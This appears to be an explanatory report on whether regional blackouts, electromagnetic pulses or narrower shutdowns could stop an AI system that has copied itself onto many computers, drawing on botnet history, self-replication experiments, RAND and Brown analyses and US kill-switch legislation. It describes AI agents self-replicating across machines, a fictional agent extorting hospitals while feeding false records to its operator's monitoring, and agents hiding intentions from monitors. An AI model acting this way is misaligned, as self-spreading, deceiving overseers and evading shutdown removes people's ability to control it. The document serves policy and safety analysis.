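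Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker declined faster there. Internet providers may have ignored Conficker because its creators could no longer use it. Asghari told the trade magazine CIO that the remaining users "might remain infected forever" (*Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete*).

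A government facing a dangerous AI system would presumably try much harder, so Conficker's rate of decline probably understates how quickly the copies could be removed. But Conficker was also easier to remove in some respects, because its creators had given up and defenders could identify infected computers when those computers contacted them.

An AI model copied onto home computers would probably survive an outage, as Conficker would, rather than be erased like Mirai, because its weights are normally stored on a drive. If its copies could also search for new machines, as Mirai's did, copies outside a region could reinfect it after it was cleaned.

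### Which AI models fit on a home computer

The most useful part of a home computer for running an AI model is its graphics card, which has its own fast memory. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2025 how large a model a single top gaming card could hold. The card's memory must hold the model's weights, a cache for the text it is working on, and some overhead.

Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory. In Epoch AI's calculation, the cache takes about 7 gigabytes for a text of roughly 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and overhead takes about 2. That leaves 23 gigabytes for the model's weights. Compressed weights take about 0.54 bytes each, so the card can hold a model with around 40 billion weights. The previous top card, with 24 gigabytes, could hold about 27 billion.

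Models of this size matched the world's best models after an average lag of 6.3 months on a combined index of several tests and 12.4 months on a ranking based on users' preferences. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer. The data end in August 2025, and most homes don't have a graphics card that costs over $2,000.

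The best open-weight models are closer to the frontier, but they need much more hardware. Epoch AI found that they had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Its *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months in October for hacking and other cybersecurity skills. A model with a trillion weights, compressed in the same way, would need 540 gigabytes, the combined memory of 17 top gaming graphics cards.

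Home hardware may soon run models as capable as today's large ones. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that by late 2027 a single RTX 5090 graphics card would run a future model as capable as GLM 5.2, a leading open-weight model. The full GLM 5.2 does not fit on that card. The best data-centre systems will probably have improved by then too.

The strongest systems depend on data centres, though weaker ones can run in homes. A laptop program that uses a powerful model over the internet can do little once the data centre goes offline. However, a regional blackout would not necessarily stop the strongest systems first, since most data centres have generators.

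Some large AI sites have no backup power, but a government that knew which site to stop would have little reason to cut power to everyone else. The case for a regional shutdown is strongest when copies are spread across many unknown machines, and those copies are probably of the smaller models.

### AI models that copied themselves in a laboratory

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) showed that an AI model can break into another computer and set up a working copy of itself there. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the tests and published the results in May. The most successful open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, produced a working copy in 16 of 48 attempts (33 percent), not counting 11 in which it refused the task. With so few attempts, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be from about 22 to 47 percent.

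Three other open-weight models succeeded in 0, 13 and 19 percent of counted attempts. The researchers also tested closed models, which could not access their own weights and copied an open-weight model instead. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81 percent of counted attempts, compared with 6 percent for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. Developers have released stronger models since, so these rates may be out of date.

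In another test, the new copies went on to make copies themselves. Starting from a machine in Canada, Qwen3.6-27B set up copies in the United States, Finland and India, one after another, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first instruction. This speed is consistent with the warning by Colgan and colleagues about agents that move faster than people can order a shutdown.

Attacking machines in the tests was much easier than it would be on the real internet. The researchers planted a simple weakness in each machine, left out the usual defences and told the model which machine to attack. Every machine also had a data-centre graphics card. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding exposed machines with suitable hardware, which they did not test. The experiments measured what the models could do when instructed, so they are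 not evidence that a model would try to spread on its own.

The tests did not involve consumer devices either. Air and colleagues point out that Qwen3.6-27B is small enough for a top gaming graphics card, but they ran it on a card with 80 gigabytes of memory. By Epoch AI's estimates, a compressed model of that size working with 20,000 tokens of text would need nearly 33 gigabytes, slightly more than an RTX 5090 has. Some models need less memory for the text, and a computer can use its slower main memory for part of the work. A copy could therefore plausibly run on a home computer, but it might be slower or less capable than the copies in the tests.

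### An invented example with 10,000 copies

How many copies a regional blackout stops depends heavily on where the copies are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 copies of an AI system are running and that 6,000 of them are in the region that a government blacks out. The blackout stops 95 percent of those, or 5,700, and the other 300 continue on batteries, generators or solar power. The 4,000 copies outside the region are unaffected, so 4,300 copies keep running.

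In general, if N copies are running, a share r of them is in the region, and the outage stops a share s of those, then N × (1 − r × s) copies continue. Even a blackout that stopped every copy in the region (s = 1) would leave 4,000 running in this example. A government could stop 99 percent of all copies only if at least 99 percent of them were in the region.

The 5,700 stopped copies can restart when the power returns. If the other 4,300 have not multiplied in the meantime, the worldwide total goes back to 10,000. If they have doubled to 8,600, the total rises to 14,300, which is more than before the blackout.

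A pulse might destroy some copies permanently. If it ruined the storage in 10 percent of the region's 6,000 affected devices, it would remove 600 copies and leave 9,400, most of them on machines that needed only electricity or a restart. The 10 percent is also invented, since no published test supports a particular figure.

Suppose a much more effective measure destroyed 99 percent of the 10,000 copies worldwide. The remaining 100 would have to double about 6.6 times (log₂ 100) to get back to 10,000. At Mirai's initial pace of one doubling every 75 minutes, this would take a little over eight hours. At one doubling a day, it would take about a week, and at one a month, more than half a year.

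Real outbreaks eventually stop doubling. Conficker's growth levelled off as it ran out of vulnerable computers, and an AI model would also need machines powerful enough to run it. Owners might repair their devices once they knew of the danger. The calculation is closer to a worst case than a forecast, but it shows that destroying 99 percent of the copies could help only temporarily if the rest can spread quickly.

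### The best case for an outage

An outage would slow the spread of software within the region, because a computer that is off can neither spread an infection nor catch one. *Modeling Botnet Propagation Using Time Zones* (Dagon, Zou and Lee, 2006) calls this effect a "natural quarantine". The study covered about 50 networks of infected computers, one of which had more than 350,000 machines. Activity rose and fell every day, probably because people switched off their computers at night.

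Their model can be used to estimate roughly what an outage would do. Let α be the share of computers online. A new infection needs both an infected computer and a vulnerable one online, so the rate of new infections within the region is proportional to α². Cleaning usually needs only the infected computer online, so its rate is proportional to α. If an outage reduced the online share from 100 to 5 percent, new infections would fall to 0.25 percent of their previous rate and clean-ups to 5 percent of theirs.

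By this measure, an outage hinders the software more than it hinders the people removing it. But infections arriving from outside the region fall only in proportion to α, because the computers sending them are still online. Spread between computers outside the region does not slow. The nightly pattern also shows that a pause achieves little by itself, since the infected computers came back online each morning.

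An outage could also interrupt coordination. If the copies were dividing up a task or waiting for orders, many would lose contact as home routers and mobile masts stopped working. Conficker became far less dangerous once its creators could not reach most of the infected computers, but defenders achieved this by taking over internet addresses, without cutting power. Breaking contact might work less well against AI agents that carry their own model. The copies in the Palisade tests had everything they needed to run on the new machine, so they did not depend on a central computer.

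The greatest benefit would be a few days for engineers to study the software, write a tool that detects it and repair the weakness it had used to spread. The delay would help most if officials acted early, nearly all the copies were in one region and the surviving copies spread slowly. The engineers would need working computers and communications, so they would have to be outside the blackout or have their own power.

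### Finding and cleaning the copies before they reconnect

People can use this extra time for cleaning only if they know where the copies are. Asghari and colleagues could not count the computers infected with Conficker exactly, even though those computers contacted the defenders every day. This was because they saw internet addresses, and a home connection in Germany typically got a new one every 24 hours. Antonakakis and colleagues could identify the type or maker of a device in only 31.5 percent of the responses they collected from addresses infected with Mirai.

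An AI system's copies might be harder to find, because they would not necessarily contact an address that defenders controlled. Copying a model leaves signs, such as large file transfers and heavy use of graphics cards, but ordinary AI work produces the same signs. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder, and most homes have nobody looking for one. A stored copy that is not running produces no signs until someone examines the drive.

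An outage makes the search harder while it lasts, because a computer without power sends no traffic and nobody can scan it over a network. The authorities would have to restore electricity before most of the cleaning could begin, while keeping each device off the internet until someone had checked it. Internet providers can identify the customer behind an address, contact them and quarantine an uncleaned machine. But a device quarantined on its home connection might still get online through a mobile phone or a neighbour's Wi-Fi.

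To continue the invented example, suppose the region has 10 million devices to check and 5,700 of them, or about one in 1,750, hold a stopped copy. If the detection tool wrongly flagged 1 percent of clean devices, it would raise about 100,000 false alarms, or more than 17 for every real copy. If it also missed 5 percent of the real copies, 285 of them would go back online.

A slow clean-up would leave many more. If owners cleaned their devices at the median rate for Conficker, about 3,600 of the 5,700 would still hold a copy after a year. An emergency campaign should do better, particularly with routers and other devices that a company can repair remotely. It would do worse with old computers that no longer receive updates and backup drives whose owners have forgotten what is on them.

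Cleaning a device must also include repairing the weakness that let the software in. Asghari and colleagues compared Conficker with GameoverZeus, a newer and more serious infection, and found that about 15 percent of the IP addresses with GameoverZeus also appeared in the Conficker records. Changes in users' addresses may have inflated that figure, but the overlap within single days was still 6 percent, even though each infection affected only a small percentage of internet users. A device that is cleaned but not repaired can catch the same software again as soon as it reconnects, as restarted routers did with Mirai.

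## Regional shutdowns compared with narrower emergency measures

A regional shutdown looks most useful when software has spread to many unidentified machines, but in that situation it is also likely to miss many copies. Researchers at RAND and Brown University have compared drastic shutdowns with other ways of stopping a rogue AI. RAND's paper, from November 2025, covers measures with worldwide reach, including an electromagnetic pulse. The Brown paper, from October 2026, covers cutting power to the site where an AI system is running. Both groups are sceptical of the measures they examined, for different reasons.

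### RAND's four conditions for using a pulse

In the RAND paper, Vermeer assumes the worst case, in which an AI system has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens catastrophe. He considers only measures with global effect that the United States could take quickly and without other countries' help. Few measures besides a pulse meet all these criteria. He argues that a pulse would be viable only under four conditions.

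The pulse would first have to damage or disrupt enough of the equipment the AI depends on. Vermeer considers this highly uncertain and notes that the buildings housing large computing centres may shield their contents especially well. He adds that a pulse might still cut off the AI's power by disabling the grid. But most data centres have generators. The published tests of ordinary devices are too few and too old to show what share would fail, and a pulse might do more damage to home computers on long cables than to the machines best able to run a powerful model.

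The United States would also need enough suitable weapons and missiles. Vermeer assumes it has enough, or could get them, for a short list of targets such as one country's data centres. He estimates that exposing a country the size of the United States to a strong pulse would take dozens of detonations, and that a global effect would probably take hundreds. A short list would not help against copies on consumer devices, which are wherever people live. If a government did have a list of sites, it could act against them in other ways, and Vermeer suggests cutting the power to a group of data centres, or to a region, in preference to a pulse. A shortage of weapons is therefore least likely when the targets are few and known, which is also when a pulse is least necessary.

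The third condition is that the pulse hurts the AI more than it hurts the people fighting it. Vermeer warns that the AI might recover from backups or keep control of shielded robots, while people would have crippled the computers, telephones and power supplies they needed to respond. Most of the evidence supports this warning. Stored copies of the AI can survive a blackout, cleaning infected machines takes electricity and communications, and long outages kill people. The condition might hold for an AI that ran at a few unprotected sites and had no backups, but a government could stop that system by switching off those sites.

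Finally, the attack must not provoke nuclear retaliation. A global pulse from American nuclear weapons would cripple other countries' infrastructure. Vermeer writes that without communication beforehand and a credible way to signal its purpose, the attack would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war. He thinks even partner nations might respond in kind.

### The risk of nuclear escalation

A false alarm in January 1995 showed how hard such signalling can be. Russian radar crews detected a research rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights, and thought it might be an American missile. One fear was that it would explode at high altitude and blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase he would use to authorise a nuclear strike. The alarm ended within minutes, once it was clear the rocket was not heading for Russia.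 Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

That was a single unarmed rocket, launched in peacetime with advance notice. A government using a pulse against an AI system would be launching nuclear weapons during a crisis, possibly while the AI was disrupting communications or forging messages.

A government that set off a pulse only over its own territory would threaten its rivals less directly, but their satellites and radars would still detect the launch. The effects could also cross borders. Radiation from the Starfish Prime test of 1962 disabled several satellites over the following months, and far more satellites are in orbit now. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which binds the United States, Britain and Russia, prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space.

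Other governments might not believe that an AI was the real reason for an American explosion. In RAND's exercise about a global cyberattack, Smith and colleagues found that participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Foreign leaders would have to judge the explosion with less information than those players had. Explaining it to them in advance would reduce the danger but take time, and speed is one of the main reasons to consider a pulse.

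The four conditions also conflict with one another. More detonations would damage more equipment, but they would do more harm to people and look more like an attack. The chance of meeting all four is therefore probably lower than it would be if they were unrelated. Vermeer thinks meeting them all may be extremely unlikely and concludes that a pulse "may not be a viable technical option". He still keeps it as a last resort for an existential threat that nothing else has stopped.

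RAND presents the paper as preliminary, and Vermeer relies heavily on one technical report, by Savage and colleagues. He treats damage to electronics as the aim of a pulse and a long blackout mainly as collateral harm, but suggests that later work could examine the blackout as a way of cutting off the AI's electricity. That work seems unlikely to make a pulse much more attractive, because many data centres have their own generators and stored files survive outages well.

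The paper also considers two other measures with global reach. Vermeer concludes that shutting down the whole internet would severely disrupt essential services, is unlikely to work fully, and would contain the AI without removing it. He thinks specialised AI tools, built to hunt down the copies or compete with them for computing power, are more likely to be effective. But nobody has built such a tool for this purpose, and it might itself escape control.

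### The Brown University ladder

Colgan and colleagues start with a less extreme case and arrange the possible responses in six steps. Cutting electricity comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
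| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its passwords and accounts | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compel others to disconnect its network links | Internet carriers and exchanges, data centre operator | Many companies control the links, one missed link is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
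| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

A government would consider a regional shutdown only if narrower measures had failed. Colgan and colleagues give four ways this could happen: the developer might be unwilling to act, the developer might be unable to act, the AI might have turned the developer's own passwords and monitoring against it, or officials might not agree in time that anyone had lost control. Four separate failures would normally be unlikely to happen at once, but a capable system could try to cause all of them by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people in charge.

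The paper's example is an AI agent that a medium-sized company has built for commercial hacking work. The company licensed a closed model, adapted it and runs it on rented machines in a shared data centre, so the original developer cannot switch it off. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins to extract payments. It also sends the company false records, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

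Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose this middle-range case, in which the system is dangerous enough to justify cutting its power but not so dangerous that everyone ignores the law. In a threat to civilisation, they write, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles, while in a minor incident the developer itself could stop the system.

The case for cutting power also depends on the agent staying where it is. The paper explicitly excludes agents that could quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, although its fictional agent has weeks of access to hundreds of networks. An agent with that access might still be unable to move if it could not reach its own weights, as the closed models in Palisade's tests could not, or if the hacked computers were too weak to run it. The paper's analysis would not cover an agent that had already copied itself to thousands of home computers. The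 paper therefore supports cutting power only in a narrow set of cases, and even then to one known site rather than a region.

### What American law allows

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if an AI system escaped control tomorrow and someone had to cut its power, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". They think the realistic way to force an unwilling company to shut down is through the courts. They call disconnection from the grid "at best a weak backstop" and list obstacles including the difficulty of finding the right building, backup power and uncertain legal authority.

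Grid rules do not anticipate the need to disconnect an industrial site urgently because its computers are harming people far away. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), a report on the paper, adds that officials might eventually get a court order, but perhaps too late to stop the agent from copying itself.

Federal emergency powers over electricity exist mainly to keep it flowing. The Federal Power Act lets the Department of Energy order companies to generate and deliver power in an emergency. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration has used authority meant for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. In September 2026 a federal appeals court struck down one of these orders, which had kept a Michigan plant open. The judges thought the government's broad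 definition of an emergency would lead to repeated federal intervention that the law does not allow (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

The ruling does not settle whether the department could order a utility to cut off a customer. It suggests that judges would look closely at any new use of the power, though an AI system attacking hospitals is much closer to a sudden emergency than the planned closure of a coal plant is. A separate 2015 provision lets the department order measures to protect the grid after the president declares a grid security emergency, for example over a cyberattack. That provision might cover an AI system that was attacking the grid, but it is a poorer fit for one that was extorting money from hospitals.

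A 2025 Texas law requires many of the largest new electricity customers, including data centres, to install equipment that lets their utility disconnect them remotely in a severe power shortage. The law is meant to prevent a wider blackout, so it does not clearly authorise anyone to use that equipment against an AI system.

The federal government has already stopped AI models much faster by other means. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent rules for when to use it. The order worked because Anthropic obeyed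 it and controlled the servers, but it would not have stopped copies on other people's machines.

Colgan and colleagues' finding about electricity law, if correct, therefore matters mainly when the developer is unwilling or unable to help. A regional blackout would need even broader authority than disconnecting one building, because officials would be cutting off millions of people who had nothing to do with the AI system.

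### Stopping one model, one building or one connection

The narrower a measure is, the more officials need to know before they can use it. The speeds in this table are rough judgments for cases where someone has already found the system and decided to act.

| Measure | What it stops | Likely speed | Harm to other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting down a closed model | That model, on servers the developer controls | Minutes to hours | Customers lose a service they may depend on |
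| Switching off one facility from inside | Every computer in the building | Minutes with the operator's help, much longer without it | Other companies in the building go offline |
| Cutting one facility's network links | Its contact with the outside, while its computers keep running | Minutes for a known link, longer to find them all | Other companies there lose their connections |
| Cutting one facility's grid supply | Nothing at first if backup power works | Minutes technically, much longer legally | Small, unless the building contains vital services |
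| Blacking out a region | Most devices without batteries or generators | Hours or more to coordinate | Widespread illness, deaths and economic loss |
| Setting off a pulse | An unknown share of devices | Depends on the weapons and on warning other countries | Possibly a long blackout and nuclear war |

A developer shutting down its own model affects the fewest bystanders, though the effects can still be broad, as they were with Anthropic's worldwide withdrawal. Companies that rely on a model for customer service or hospital paperwork would lose it without warning. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful systems run across many computers, so turning off one server may not be enough. Companies are therefore trying layered defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop AI agents and shut down the resources they need.

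OpenAI overhauled its response after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and now aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An AI monitor checks the agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble. An automated shutdown could happen much faster than one ordered by a committee, and the narrower it is, the less disruption a false alarm would cause. But the procedure only works if the monitor detects the problem, and an agent that hides its intentions could evade detection.

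For shutting down a single data centre, the operator's cooperation is much more useful than the utility's, because the operator can turn off the servers directly. The utility can cut only the outside supply, and the site has batteries and generators designed to keep it running without that. In a shared building, the operator may also be able to disconnect one customer's machines and leave the rest running.

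Cutting the network leaves the computers on, so engineers can study the isolated system and reconnect the site quickly if the alarm was false. The AI cannot send instructions or copies of itself over the cut links, but it can continue anything it is able to do locally, and any copy that has already left is unaffected. The measure could also fail if officials miss a single link.

None of these measures reaches thousands of unknown home computers, but there is a narrower approach for those too. Between August 2024 and January 2025, the FBI deleted spying software called PlugX from about 4,200 American computers under a series of court warrants, without cutting off anyone's power. The operation was possible because investigators in France had gained access to a server that the infected computers contacted. It took about five months, far longer than the AI models in Palisade's tests needed to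 copy themselves. Courts might move faster in an emergency, but investigators would still need a way to find and reach the machines. A blackout would hinder such an operation because the machines would be off.

### The case for preparing a physical shutdown

Many supporters of physical shutdown want a tested way to stop particular machines when software controls have failed, rather than a regional blackout. AI systems need chips, electricity and cables, and a person beside the equipment can remove any of these without going through the software. Vermeer told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", since it may only mean unplugging a cable.

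The best argument for adding a physical cutoff is that physical and software controls tend to fail for different reasons. Suppose a developer's shutdown command fails in 10 percent of emergencies and a physical cutoff fails in 30 percent. If the failures are unrelated, both fail together in only 3 percent (0.10 × 0.30). An AI system that had deceived the operator could defeat both at once, so the benefit would probably be smaller. An imperfect cutoff could still be worth having if nobody treats it as a guarantee.

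Physical controls could also be built into the chips. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could require a regular "keep-alive" message from the authorities and stop working if none arrived. A data centre could not get around this with a generator. Chips already in use would lack this feature, as would home graphics cards unless the rule covered them too. Anyone who seized or blocked the signal could also stop every computer that relied on it, including those in hospitals.

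Preparation may matter more than equipment. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, describes its proposal as more a set of procedures for shutting down dangerous systems quickly than a physical switch. Participants in RAND's exercise wanted a detailed response plan before any crisis, along with tougher infrastructure and faster analysis of attacks. Gruetzemacher distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. No shutdown would work in the second kind, so he argues for investing in resilience now to limit what an AI system could attack.

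Critics think the term "kill switch" oversimplifies the problem. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Hall that it is "reductive" to treat such a complicated web of technologies as one switch. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a compulsory switch would itself lead to disaster. A remote shutdown command would be a tempting target for hackers, which is a good reason to keep some controls manual and local.

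Vermeer himself doubts that anyone would use the switch. He told Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned", because a company that shuts down its system loses business and may fall behind competitors. Clear rules made in advance could help by settling who decides, what evidence is required and who bears the cost. These objections are much weaker against a cutoff for one data centre than against a regional blackout. Both would require the same decision on the same uncertain evidence, but a mistaken blackout would harm far more people.

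### Proposals in Washington and London

The break-in at Hugging Face brought these ideas into mainstream politics in July 2026. They gained more support in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and the company's co-founder Jack Clark raised the possibility of mandatory kill switches. President Donald Trump seemed less worried. Axios quotes him as saying that people "always have something to stop them".

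Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences created in* that the British government had rejected calls for a kill switch by 14 September. The headline quotes the argument that Britain would still face superintelligent systems built in the United States. Neither a national switch nor a regional blackout could reach systems abroad. But a switch could still be useful, because Britain has its own data centres and an incident could begin in one. Ministers already have emergency powers to restrict electricity under the Energy Act 1976, though nobody has used them to stop an AI system.

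In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. The bill would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. A company that offers such a system to others is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and could face penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

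The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that companies offer to others. The revenue threshold would probably also exclude the medium-sized company in the Brown paper's example. The bill mainly addresses a company's control over its own systems, the third rung of the ladder, and does little about copies on machines the company cannot reach. Colgan and colleagues similarly argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

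At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected chair of their caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, the bill will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
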